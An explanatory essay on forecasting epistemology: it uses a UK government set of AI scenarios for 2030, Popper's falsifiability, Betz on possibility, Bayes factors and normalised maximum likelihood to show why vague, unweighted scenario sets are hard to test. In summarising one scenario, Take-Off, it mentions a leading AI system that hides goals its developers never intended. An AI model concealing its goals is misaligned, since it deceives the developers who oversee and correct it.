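# Why scenario forecasts without probabilities are hard to test, and how vagueness weakens the evidence for a model

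## What scenarios and forecasts say about the future

A scenario describes one way the future could go, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Governments, oil companies, climate scientists and military planners write scenarios, usually a few at a time, to help people prepare for an uncertain future. Readers often mistake scenarios for forecasts, and the writers sometimes do too. Since most scenarios come without a probability, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the writers understood the world well.

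The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, describes five possible futures for artificial intelligence so that policy teams can test their plans against them. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and adds little to economic growth. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best commercial ones, and criminals and hostile states use them heavily. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does, the economy booms and employment holds steady. Transformation Economy has the same technology but recession-level unemployment. In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029, and the leading system hides goals that its developers never intended.

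The Government Office for Science scored each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. Slow Burn scores 1 on capability and 4 on security, while Take-Off scores 5 on capability and 1 on security. The six scales allow 15,625 combinations, so five scenarios are a tiny sample. The office calls the scenarios tools for exploring uncertainty and "not predictions", and puts estimates of their likelihood "outside the scope of this report". It adds that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, that the real future will include elements from each, and that all five leave out any UK government response.

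Events by 2030 could hardly contradict the office's five scenarios. If unemployment soars, as in Transformation Economy, while many countries compete to build the best models, as in Open Frontier, no single scenario contains that pair, but the office told its readers to expect a mixture. If AI disappoints, the result is roughly Slow Burn. If the outcome resembles none of the five, the mismatch might be due to laws and spending that ministers introduced in the intervening four years, which the scenarios leave out by design.

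The office does make some claims that could prove false. One of its key findings is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase". The lowest score on the capability scale still stands for systems substantially better than those of 2026, the lowest score on adoption still means widespread use, and AI writes nearly all code by 2030 even in the two slowdown scenarios. Every scenario would be wrong if capabilities had stalled in the summer of 2026 or if human programmers were still writing most software in 2030. These claims are cautious, though, given what AI could already do when the office published them.

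Other findings are harder to test. The Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated, yet in its Open Frontier scenario many companies and nations compete in that market. These are consistent, since a scenario can describe an outcome its author doesn't expect. But the office gives no probability, so readers can't tell whether it considers the chance of Open Frontier to be one in three or one in fifty. It also tells readers not to interpret any of these findings as predictions.

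### The terms

Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, counted the words in 77 published definitions and found more agreement than scenario writers' long-standing complaints about the term suggest. The typical definition describes a plausible story about the future, shaped by forces outside the reader's control and one of a set of stories that differ in important ways. "Possible" appeared 26 times and "plausible" 19 times, but no word for likelihood was among the 26 most common terms. This is partly because Spaniol and Rowland drew mostly on a school of planning that developed at the oil company Shell and avoids probabilities.

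So Take-Off is a *scenario*. A *scenario set* is the group of scenarios that one author or body publishes together, such as Take-Off and its four companions. A *forecast* may or may not include a probability. Both "unemployment will pass 8% in 2030" and "there is a 20% chance that unemployment will pass 8% in 2030" are forecasts.

A *conditional projection* is a claim about what would happen if stated conditions held, such as "if the wheat harvest fails, bread will cost more by spring". Climate scientists use emissions scenarios in this way. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Scenario Culture* that the scientists work out what would follow for the climate if each set of assumptions came about, without trying to predict how people will behave. A conditional projection can turn out false only if its conditions come true, so after a good harvest the price of bread does not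 test the claim.

A *scenario weight* is the probability that someone gives to one scenario in a set, as in "Slow Burn, 25%". Weights add up to 100% only if exactly one scenario in the set must happen. If a set leaves out some possible futures, Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest putting some probability on an extra "something else" scenario. This does not help when scenarios overlap, as the five British ones do, because the same future could fit two of them.

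*Outcome criteria* are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a described event happened. For example, a forecaster might count unemployment as recession-level if the official quarterly rate reaches 8% in any quarter of 2030.

### Two separate omissions

The British scenarios have no probabilities and only loose outcome criteria, two separate problems that critics of such documents tend to conflate. Slow Burn brings "minimal" economic uplift and Open Frontier brings "modest" uplift, but no figure separates the two. The Government Office for Science asks policy teams to work out what they would need to measure to know which future they were heading for. Some details are more precise, such as openly released models trailing the best ones by around 18 months in Transformation Economy. But the office doesn't say how many such details have to come true before a scenario counts as having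 happened.

Either omission can occur without the other, as a few remarks about tomorrow's weather show.

| | Outcome criteria fixed | Outcome criteria loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability given** | "There is a 70% chance that the airport gauge will collect at least 1 mm of rain tomorrow." | "There is a 70% chance of miserable weather tomorrow." |
| **No probability given** | "The airport gauge could collect at least 1 mm of rain tomorrow." | "Tomorrow could be miserable." |

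Anyone can check a forecast of "a 70% chance of at least 1 mm of rain" against a rain gauge, and after a few hundred such forecasts can see whether it rained that much on about 70% of the days. "The gauge could collect at least 1 mm" describes the event just as clearly, but it gives no probability, so it fits a dry day as well as a wet one. "A 70% chance of miserable weather" gives a probability but doesn't define the event. After a day with both drizzle and sunshine, people can disagree about whether the weather was miserable, so nobody can score the forecast. "Tomorrow could be miserable" has both faults.

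Someone who says "it will rain" gives no probability but implies near certainty, so a dry day counts heavily against the forecast. Leaving out the probability therefore makes a forecast hardest to test when it uses words like "could", "may" and "plausible". Flat statements can still have loose criteria. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in her foreword to the British scenarios that AI will clearly have "a profound impact by 2030", but that statement gives no criterion for what would count as profound.

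Professional planners also make forecasts that have only one of the two things a test needs, a probability and a rule for judging the outcome. Wheatcroft and colleagues describe four climate scenarios, the Representative Concentration Pathways, with radiative forcing of 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is roughly the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. Scientists can estimate it, but the pathways have no probabilities. The rule for judging them is also incomplete, because the true figure will not be exactly 4.5 and someone has to decide how close is close enough. An energy planner who gave a 40% chance to a "high" electricity price without naming a price would have a probability but no rule for judging the outcome.

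### Where scenarios came from and what people do with them

Scenario writing began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American defence think tank RAND, wrote hypothetical paths to war with the Soviet Union. Kahn had no use for probabilities in scenarios, and in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) he insisted that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device". Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, both corporate planners, sought him out in the 1960s. According to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Wilson's team gave intuitive probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market. Wack's team gave none to its futures for oil, partly because numbers would have made the stories look like forecasts. Wilson later moved to the consultancy SRI International, worked closely with the Shell planners and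 dropped probabilities as well. Some American planners kept them, but Shell's approach became the dominant one. Harvard Business Review (2013) cites a US government estimate that 85% of the scenario studies in one survey derived from Shell's process.

How much a missing probability matters depends on what the scenario is for. A team can use a scenario to rehearse decisions, imagining itself in the described world and asking whether its plan would still work. The UK's health department did this with three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extending each one and asking clinicians, regulators and others what it would mean for patients and staff. Like a fire drill, a rehearsal can be useful even if the event never happens, and it can be judged by whether the plan improved. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack,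 Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as helping with strategy and learning "without trying to predict the future".

Judgements of likelihood can still influence scenarios used to rehearse plans. The health department took advanced AI as given and left out both slowdown scenarios. It may only have wanted the hardest tests for its plans, or its officials may have thought a slowdown unlikely. Because the department gave no probabilities, readers can't tell which.

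Someone who writes a scenario as a warning wants others to act before the danger arrives, which makes sense only if the danger is likely enough, or bad enough, to justify acting. Art Kleiner, writing in strategy+business, recalls helping an internet service provider write four scenarios at the height of the dot-com bubble. Three were optimistic, and in the fourth, called Gruel, investors stopped funding internet start-ups. Kleiner could not get the managers to take Gruel seriously, they built up no reserves, and the company did not survive. The warning was not false, but it gave the managers no particular reason to give Gruel more weight than the other scenarios. Kleiner later wrote that with closer attention he might have told them Gruel was predetermined, which would have been a forecast.

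Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that Shell's planners showed top managers two families of scenarios in September 1972, about a year before the 1973 oil shock. In the A family, a disruption to the oil supply occurred in 1975. In the B family there was enough oil, and the planners included it largely to show managers how much luck that would take. One B scenario, nicknamed "three miracles", needed large finds in every oil province at once, and Shell's explorers gave each province about a 30% chance. If the finds were independent, the chance of success in just three provinces would be below 3%. The planners therefore reasoned with probabilities, though they attached none to the scenarios themselves.

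Wack calls the A family of scenarios "the most likely outcome". He writes that by 1973 his team did not know how soon the disruption would come or how high prices would go, but "we knew it would happen." These are forecasts, even if they are called scenarios. The disruption came with the oil embargo of autumn 1973, about two years earlier than the scenarios had dated it. Wack's account is first-hand, but he published it twelve years after the crisis, when he knew which family had proved right.

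Admirers have claimed more for scenarios than Wack did. Kleiner's article in strategy+business credits scenario planning with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the price shock of 1979, the collapse of the oil market in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. The charge that scenario writers escape testing applies to claims like this. A scenario used only to prepare for possible events need not predict anything. But when people use a scenario as a prediction, or later cite it as a successful one, it is fair to ask what probability its writers gave it at the time and how the other scenarios turned out. In October 2002, Shell celebrated thirty years of scenarios in London, with the names of old ones painted on the walls. Kleiner noted that a number of these had come true against expectation and some had never come to pass.

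## What it takes for events to contradict a set of scenarios

Events can contradict a claim only if the claim rules out something that might happen. This idea owes most to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to separate science from other kinds of belief. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the English edition of a 1934 book, Popper (1959) compared the laws of nature to prohibitions. For example, the law of conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion machines, so one working machine would refute it. On his account, a claim is testable if it forbids at least one observable outcome.

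No observation can contradict the statement "There are white ravens." However many black ravens someone counts, a white one may live elsewhere or hatch later. Popper called such statements metaphysical, by which he meant untestable rather than meaningless.

The more conceivable outcomes a claim rules out, the more informative and testable it is, because each of those outcomes would prove it wrong. Popper called the set of ruled-out outcomes the claim's *empirical content*. For example, British unemployment in 2030 could be forecast to peak above 3%, above 8%, or between 8% and 9%. Each forecast has more empirical content than the previous one, because it rules out everything that one does and more.

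Each forecast is also less probable than the one before it. A forecaster might put them at 99%, 10% and 4%, but could not sensibly reverse the order, because every future in which unemployment peaks between 8% and 9% is also one in which it peaks above 8%. Popper concluded that the more a theory says, the less probable it is before anyone looks at the evidence. He argued that anyone who values high probability above all should say very little, or nothing. He gave palmists and soothsayers no credit for successful predictions, because these were so cautious and imprecise that they were almost bound to come true. *Empirical content of theories in judgment and decision making* similarly argues that many theories in decision research are so weakly formulated that they partly escape critical tests.

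Ranking claims by the outcomes they forbid works only when one claim forbids every outcome the other forbids, so we can't use it to decide whether "unemployment will pass 8%" has more content than "governments will sign a treaty on AI".

A single scenario rules out many outcomes if someone reads it as a forecast. Suppose a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true. The chance that all ten come true is about 11%. The British scenario Take-Off would be a very bold forecast if read this way, though it was not offered as one.

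### The argument premise by premise

The case that events cannot contradict a typical scenario set goes like this:

1. The claim that something could happen by a certain date is consistent with everything that people might observe by that date.
2. Scenarios published together forbid, at most, the outcomes that match none of them.
3. They forbid even those outcomes only if the authors declare the set exhaustive, so that one of the scenarios must occur.
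4. Most authors make no such declaration.

Conclusion: no outcome contradicts most scenario sets.

The premise that events can't contradict a "could" statement seems secure at first. If a planner writes that unemployment could pass 8% by the end of 2030, and it peaks at 5%, the planner can fairly reply that many things that could have happened didn't. This problem is worse than the difficulty of refuting the claim that white ravens exist. Nobody can finish searching the world for white ravens, but the unemployment figures for 2030 will be available by the following spring, and they still won't settle whether the planner was wrong. The deadline would make the forecast testable if it said that unemployment will pass 8%, but it doesn't help when the forecast says only that it could.

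A scenario usually includes an account of causes, which people can sometimes test before the predicted date. Suppose that in a scenario unemployment passes 8% in 2030 because firms replace staff with AI. In 2027 economists could compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that had not adopted it. If the early adopters had not cut more jobs, that would be evidence against the proposed cause three years before the predicted date. Unemployment could still pass 8% for some other reason, but readers would have less reason to expect it.

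Popper argues that the bare statement that an element with atomic number 72 exists is untestable. Chemists looked for the element in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Those predictions could have turned out wrong, and they helped chemists find the element, hafnium. A causal story makes a scenario testable in the same way only if the authors commit themselves to it. If firms "may" dismiss staff, events can't contradict the mechanism, just as they couldn't contradict an outcome that "could" happen.

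The premise about sets is a matter of logic. "One of these five futures will occur" is false only if all five fail, so every scenario that the authors add shrinks what the set forbids. So does a looser standard for a match. Suppose the UK Government Office for Science had announced that one of its five scenarios would occur, and that a scenario counts as having occurred if the real 2030 lies within one point of it on all six of the office's scales. Each scenario would match at most 729 of the 15,625 possible combinations, and the five together at most 3,645, so the set would forbid more than three-quarters of them. With a tolerance of two points, a scenario that scored 3 on every scale would match all 15,625 and forbid nothing. (The combinations aren't equally likely, so these shares are not the chance of failure.)

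Declaring a set of scenarios exhaustive doesn't always make it possible for events to contradict it. "Growth will be below 1%, between 1% and 3%, or above 3%" covers every case by arithmetic, so it is a tautology, and Popper held that tautologies have no content. Adding the "something else" scenario that Wheatcroft and colleagues recommend has the same effect, because some member of the set then occurs whatever happens. Only the scenario weights then have content. Shell's two families of oil scenarios in 1972 came close to covering every case, since the oil supply would either be disrupted or not. Events could contradict the planners' belief that a disruption was coming, but could hardly contradict the pair of families.

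Events can contradict a set of scenarios presented as exhaustive only if the set leaves out some conceivable outcome. If a central bank published three paths for inflation, the highest peaking at 6%, and announced that inflation would follow one of them, a peak of 9% would prove the bank wrong.

The last premise, that most authors don't make such announcements, is based on customary practice, not a count of authors. The typical definition that Spaniol and Rowland found does not require a set of scenarios to cover every outcome, and the British office told its readers to expect a mixture.

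Events can't contradict a set of scenarios that is not exhaustive and makes claims only about what could happen, and many published scenarios are of this kind. Planners can still criticise such a scenario by asking whether its causes make sense. Popper made a similar point about metaphysics in notes he added to the English edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, where he wrote that people can rationally argue about and criticise some metaphysical doctrines even though nothing can refute them. But planners can't treat a scenario's survival as a point in its favour because, as Popper noted, it is easy to construct any number of theories that are compatible with whatever people have observed.

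### Possibilities that physics or logic refutes

A claim that something could happen may mean that the world itself leaves it open (real possibility) or only that nothing people know rules it out (epistemic possibility). Gregor Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, argues that every judgement about real possibility depends on one about epistemic possibility, because people can only go by what they know. So present knowledge can refute a claim about what could happen, even if later events can't.

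Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes how to verify or falsify a claim that something is possible. We verify it by showing that the hypothesis is consistent with background knowledge, and falsify it by showing that the hypothesis is false, given that knowledge. Verifying that the sea could rise by a metre therefore doesn't show that it will, whereas falsifying that possibility shows that it won't.

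One example is the runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself. Betz cites a 2013 paper by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues, who concluded that scientists can robustly rule out the most extreme versions. A scenario set that presented one of those versions as possible would contain a mistake, and readers could show this without waiting for the end of the century. They could also use logic alone to rule out a story in which every region's economy shrinks while the world economy grows.

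Few scenarios about politics or business can be treated this way, because little of what people know about either is as well established as physics. Shell's planners could show that the "three miracles" scenario, with its large oil finds in every province at once, was very unlikely, but not that it was impossible.

Verifying a possibility is also difficult. Climate models contain simplifications that their builders know to be false, so a future they simulate may not be possible. Betz calls it a non-trivial assumption that such models can verify possibilities at all. Researchers also disagree about the criteria for possibility. *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* counts a proposition as possible only if nobody knows it to be false and it fits at least approximate knowledge of "the basic way things are".

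The standard matters most when scientists decide which futures to put in a scenario set. *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises*, another of Betz's papers, contrasts two rules. Under *modal inductivism*, scientists include a future only if they have shown that it is possible. Under *modal falsificationism*, they include every future that nobody has shown to be impossible. Betz finds the inductivist rule in the third report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and considers it severely flawed because it leaves out surprises. His example is the ozone hole that scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985, which their models had not led them to expect. The falsificationist rule would let in such surprises, but also a great deal of speculation that nobody has refuted.

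Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, treats this as a dilemma and recommends that scientists label scenarios by several types of possibility, separating futures they have shown to be consistent with present knowledge from those somebody has merely thought of. Readers would then know which scenarios had some scientific support, though the labels would not be probabilities.

The choice of rule also affects whether events can contradict a set of scenarios. If the climate of 2100 falls outside the published range, scientists who followed the inductivist rule can reply that they hadn't yet shown this outcome to be possible. Those who followed the falsificationist rule left out only what they took to be impossible, so the outcome would contradict them. But their range is so wide that events will rarely fall outside it. In this kind of forecasting, an outcome can refute only claims that something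 is impossible, as Popper's comparison of laws with prohibitions would suggest.

### Probabilities are not strictly falsifiable either

Defenders of scenarios can make a strong argument that adding probabilities would not make a scenario set refutable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that unemployment will stay below 8%, and it reaches 9%. The forecaster can point out that things with a 30% chance happen all the time. Even a 99% forecast should fail once in a hundred times. If no event can contradict either a scenario or a probability, critics who ask for probabilities are asking scenario writers to replace one untestable statement with another, and the number may only make it look more rigorous.

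A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row. The chance is about one in a million, but anyone who tosses for long enough should expect it. The hypothesis that the coin is fair allows this result, so no finite number of tosses can strictly contradict the hypothesis. Popper accepted this logical point and wrote that it must appear as "a fatal blow" to his ideas about method. He gave an absurd consequence: given enough time, someone could "explain" the law of gravity as a coincidence among particles moving at random.

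Popper's solution was a methodological rule that scientists should never explain a repeatable effect as an accumulation of accidents. Physicists do reject probability hypotheses, by treating extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis ruled them out. The rule is a decision about when to give up a hypothesis, not a claim that improbable things never happen. Under it, a probability hypothesis rules out many results.

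Popper argued that with enough data, it hardly matters where we draw the line between improbable and too improbable, even if the choice seems arbitrary. Suppose someone tests whether a coin is fair by tossing it 10,000 times, and treats any deviation with a chance below one in a thousand as ruled out. The share of heads then has to be within about 1.6 percentage points of 50% to be consistent with a fair coin. Only about 330 of the 10,001 possible counts of heads fall in this range, so the hypothesis excludes 97% of them. With a cutoff of one in a million, the margin grows only to about 2.4 points. With a million tosses, the two margins are 0.16 and 0.24 points.

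Under this rule, a miss does little to contradict a single 70% forecast, because the miss had a 30% chance and nobody would treat that as too improbable to accept. A miss would count more against a 99.9% forecast, but Popper's own version of the rule does not quite cover that case either. He required results that people can reproduce, and the events of 2030 cannot be repeated.

Forecasters, on the other hand, make many forecasts. Suppose one of them gives a 70% chance to each of 100 unrelated events. About 70 should happen. If only 50 do, then either the probabilities were poor or the forecaster had astonishingly bad luck, because sound probabilities would produce a result that low only about once in 45,000 attempts. No single forecast among the hundred stands refuted, but the record as a whole does. (Comparing stated percentages with what happened is a check of *calibration*, and proper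 scoring rules turn the comparison into a grade.)

A set of 100 forecasts provides less evidence if the forecasts are related. If they all depend on whether AI progress stalls, they are closer to one forecast than to a hundred, and a bad result may reflect one mistake or one piece of bad luck. This is a serious problem for scenario writers because the details of a scenario tend to come true or fail together.

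Despite this objection, probabilities are still easier to test than scenarios. Nobody can apply Popper's rule to "could", because without a probability there is no way to calculate how improbable a result was. Even a minimum probability would be enough. If a planning body said that "could" meant a chance of at least 5%, and none of 100 unrelated events it described this way happened, the probability of that result would be at most 0.6% if its forecasts were right. Even one outcome can be evidence without refuting anything, because it favours the forecaster who gave it the higher probability, and the Bayes factor measures by how much.

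### Blaming the other assumptions

Even when an outcome clearly contradicts a forecast, people can disagree about what went wrong, because nobody derives a prediction from a theory alone. An astronomer who predicts a planet's position needs the law of gravity, the positions and masses of the other planets, and some trust in the telescope. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, and the astronomer cannot tell which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who later extended it from physics to knowledge in general.

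Popper agreed that a failed prediction counts against the whole system of assumptions, and that often only a scientist's instinct suggests which assumption to change. He quoted the chemist Joseph Black, who warned that "a nice adaptation of conditions" will reconcile almost any hypothesis with the facts. Scenario writers often have an adaptation ready in advance. The British office, for example, can attribute a mismatch between its scenarios and events to the government policies that the scenarios leave out.

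Popper's remedy was to accept a new assumption only if it leaves the system at least as testable as before, and preferably more so. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier met this standard by attributing the deviation to an unseen planet and calculating where it must be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. If they had found nothing there, his assumption would have failed.

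Popper's example of a bad way to rescue a theory is George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that moving objects shrink. The proposed shrinkage was just enough to explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through space. Popper first wrote that the proposal had no testable consequences. He later admitted that it had some, though fewer than Einstein's relativity, so such rescues can also be more or less testable.

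Precise models suffer less from the Duhem-Quine problem because any excuse for a wrong prediction has to account for the size of the error. Suppose a model implies that British unemployment will reach 8% in 2030, and it reaches only 5%. The modellers blame a new wage subsidy, which their model left out. In a workforce of 36 million, the gap of three percentage points is about 1.1 million jobs, so the subsidy must have saved roughly that many if they are right. If official records show that it covered 200,000 workers, it can account for little more than half a point, and the modellers need another explanation for the rest.

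If a model has many adjustable settings, its builders can explain away the failure of even a precise forecast by changing several settings at once, so it matters that they publish the settings beforehand. Precise forecasts also fail more often, which gives forecasters more failures to excuse.

If the forecast had been that AI would cause "serious disruption to jobs", the forecasters could use a subsidy of any size to explain why it hadn't happened, because nobody could work out how many jobs the subsidy needed to have saved. They might not even need that excuse, since with unemployment at 5% and a few well-publicised rounds of redundancies, they could claim that the disruption had been serious.

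## How vagueness limits the evidence a model can gain

An outcome can make a model more or less credible without refuting it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that the economy will grow next year, another gives 60%, and the economy grows. The growth refutes neither forecast, but it counts more in favour of the forecaster who said 90%.

In statistics, a model's *likelihood* is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The two forecasters have likelihoods of 0.90 and 0.60. The statistical term applies only after someone has observed the outcome, whereas in everyday English any probability is a likelihood.

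No forecaster can have a high likelihood whatever happens, because the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* compares probability to a lump of clay that a forecaster spreads over the outcomes, so putting more on one means taking some from another. If a light flashes one colour at a time, a forecaster can't give the next flash a 75% chance of being red and an 80% chance of being blue.

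A low likelihood doesn't by itself count against a model. If a coin is fair, any particular mixed sequence of twenty heads and tails is as improbable as twenty heads in a row, yet nobody stops believing the coin is fair after seeing a mixed sequence. Yudkowsky's explanation is that assigning a tiny probability to an outcome doesn't hurt a theory if no other theory assigns it a higher one.

Evidence for a model is therefore relative to a rival. The *Bayes factor* is one model's likelihood divided by the other's, so here it is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 in favour of the more confident forecaster. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) explains that multiplying the odds you gave the two models beforehand by the Bayes factor gives the odds you should give them now. Someone who thought two models equally probable and then saw a Bayes factor of 4 should think the favoured model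 four times as probable as the other, or 80% against 20%.

### Three growth scenarios and one growth figure

Suppose a planning body publishes three scenarios for next year's economy but does not say how probable each scenario is. Unlike most scenarios, each one gives probabilities for four bands of growth, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A rival forecaster, who claims no knowledge, gives each band the same probability.

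| Probability of growth | Below 0% | 0 to 2% | 2 to 4% | Above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Scenario B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Scenario C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Rival | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Growth turns out to be between 2 and 4%. This outcome had a probability of 0.70 under scenario B, so B's Bayes factor against the rival is 0.70 / 0.25 = 2.8. The factors for C and A are 0.8 and 0.2. The outcome is also fourteen times as probable under B as under A, so it is good evidence about which of the three scenarios to prefer.

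It is much less clear whether the outcome supports the planning body's overall picture of the economy. The likelihood of a scenario set is the average of its scenarios' likelihoods, weighted by the probability of each scenario, and the planning body gave no such probabilities. The set's likelihood is 0.05 if the planning body was certain of A, 0.70 if it was certain of B, and can take any value in between for other weights. The Bayes factor can therefore be anything from 0.2 to 2.8. A reader who initially thought the set and the rival equally credible could end up giving the set a probability anywhere from 17% to 74%.

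*Theory of Statistical Inference* (Evans, 2026) sets out Harold Jeffreys's scale for the strength of Bayes factors, on which a factor between 1 and about 3.2 is "barely worth mentioning" and one between 3.2 and 10 is "substantial". A factor of 0.2 means that the outcome favours the rival by five to one, so the same growth figure might be barely worth mentioning as evidence for the set or substantial evidence against it.

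Statisticians face the same difficulty. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives the example of getting two heads in ten tosses of a coin that isn't fair. This result has no single probability, because "not fair" covers every bias from slight to total. The probability is 4.4% for a fair coin, but for an unfair one it can be anything from 0 to about 30%, depending on the bias. To calculate a single number, we have to assign a probability to each bias. If all biases are equally probable, the answer is one in eleven, about 9%, and two heads favour the unfair coin by roughly two to one. The psychologist Rouder similarly argues that there is "no free lunch" in testing, meaning that a test of a hypothesis is valid only against a well-specified alternative.

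The top of the range is still useful as a limit. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (2022) describes how statisticians calculate bounds on Bayes factors by choosing, after seeing the data, the version of a hypothesis that fits the data best. Growth between 2 and 4% can favour the planning body over the rival by at most 2.8 to 1, whatever weights the planning body had in mind, so a reader who finds 2.8 unimpressive doesn't need to know the weights. But the planning body can't report 2.8 as the evidence in its favour, because 2.8 is only the maximum.

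Assigning probabilities to the scenarios gives the set a single likelihood. If the planning body had given each scenario a probability of one third, the likelihood would be (0.05 + 0.70 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.317 and the Bayes factor would be 1.27. A reader who started at 50% would move to 56%.

The gain is small because the three scenarios together cover almost every outcome. Weighted equally, they give the four bands probabilities of 0.267, 0.150, 0.317 and 0.267, close to the rival's 0.25 for each. If growth followed those probabilities, independently each year, the typical Bayes factor would take about seventy years to reach ten to one in the set's favour. If the planning body had published only scenario B, and growth followed B's probabilities, it would take four or five years to reach ten to one in B's favour.

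### Picking the best scenario afterwards

When the growth figure comes out, the planning body may be tempted to cite scenario B and say that it gave this outcome a 70% probability. But it would have cited scenario A if the economy had shrunk, and scenario C if growth had passed 4%. Depending on which of the four growth bands occurred, it would credit itself with a probability of 0.70, 0.20, 0.70 or 0.70. These sum to 2.30, but a forecast's probabilities for the four bands can't sum to more than 1.

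Yudkowsky gives the example of an experiment whose result is a whole number from 0 to 99, such as the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts. One theory puts 90% on the number 51, and another puts 90% on a number in the fifties. If the result is 51, both predictions have come true, but the fifties theory spread its 90% evenly over ten numbers, giving 9% to each, so the result favours the exact theory by ten to one. For every number in the fifties to support it as strongly as 51 supports the exact theory, the fifties theory would need to put 90% on each of the ten, which adds up to 900%. The fifties theory, which Yudkowsky calls vague, is only wide, because it gives every number a definite probability, and nobody could work out the 9% from a theory that was actually vague.

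He adds that this arithmetic protects people only if they record their predictions in advance. If a woman writes down the exact result of twenty coin tosses beforehand and seals it in an envelope, we should suspect the coin, provided she "only sealed one envelope, and not a million". Publishing three scenarios is like sealing three envelopes. Three is far fewer than a million, but there are only four bands of growth, so three scenarios could cover most of them.

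Statisticians have a way of charging for the extra envelopes, called *normalised maximum likelihood*. It works in three steps:

1. For every outcome that could have happened, find the highest probability that any member of the model gave it.
2. Add these best fits together.
3. Divide the best fit for the outcome that did happen by the total.

In the growth example, dividing 0.70 by 2.30 gives 0.304. The Bayes factor against the rival, which here is strictly a ratio of normalised likelihoods, falls from 2.8 to 1.22.

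| Credit for growth | Below 0% | 0 to 2% | 2 to 4% | Above 4% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scenario, chosen afterwards | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.30 |
| Equal weights, fixed beforehand | 0.267 | 0.150 | 0.317 | 0.267 | 1 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 0.304 | 0.087 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 1 |

*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) measures a model's complexity, or how wide a range of data it can fit, by the logarithm of the total. With four bands the total can't exceed 4. A scenario set would reach that limit if it had one scenario for each band and each gave its own band 100%. Some scenario would then fit perfectly whatever happened, so normalised maximum likelihood would give every band 0.25, and the set would do exactly as well as a rival who claims to know nothing. Yudkowsky writes, "If you are equally good at explaining any story, you have zero knowledge." In his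 example, a teacher turned around a metal plate beside a radiator before physics students came in, so they found the near side cool and the far side warm. The students suggested convection or odd patterns of metal in the plate as explanations.

Normalising doesn't require anyone to guess the weights, so it is attractive for scenarios that came without them. Whatever happens, the best-fitting scenario will have given the outcome 2.30 times the probability that the normalised figures gave it. With equal weights, the factor is 2.2 for growth between 2 and 4%, but 2.6 if the economy shrinks or grows by more than 4%. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (Barron, Roos and Watanabe, 2014) describes normalising as the minimax regret solution, which means that it makes the largest possible factor as small as it can be.

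*Testing Order Constraints* (2014) contrasts Bayes factors, which measure how far people should revise their beliefs, with normalised maximum likelihood, which identifies the model that compresses the data best. A planning body that really thought B the most probable scenario should want readers to use its weights. Publishing weights of a half for B and a quarter for each of the other two would have raised the likelihood to 0.41. Normalised maximum likelihood is the better tool when nobody published weights and nobody trusts weights supplied later.

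The penalty depends on how much the scenarios' predictions differ, not on how many scenarios there are. Three copies of scenario B would have best fits summing to 1, so they would incur no penalty. Cueva illustrates this with sixteen possible outcomes in a square grid and two models of eight probability distributions each. One model has its eight peaks clustered on one side of the diagonal, and the other has them in a checkerboard. The checkerboard model can fit more of the outcomes reasonably well, so its best fits have a larger sum and its penalty is larger. For some outcomes, Cueva's method favours the clustered model while a Bayes factor with equal weights favours the checkerboard model or neither.

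In a larger test, Cueva simulated people choosing between lotteries and checked whether various methods could identify the theory that had produced the choices. Both candidate theories had two adjustable settings, but dual theory could fit a much wider range of choices than expected utility. When expected utility had produced the data, two standard methods that penalise a model only for its number of settings picked it in 48% of simulations, no better than chance. The method that summed the best fits picked it in 99%. Readers likewise learn little about how flexible a scenario set is by counting its scenarios.

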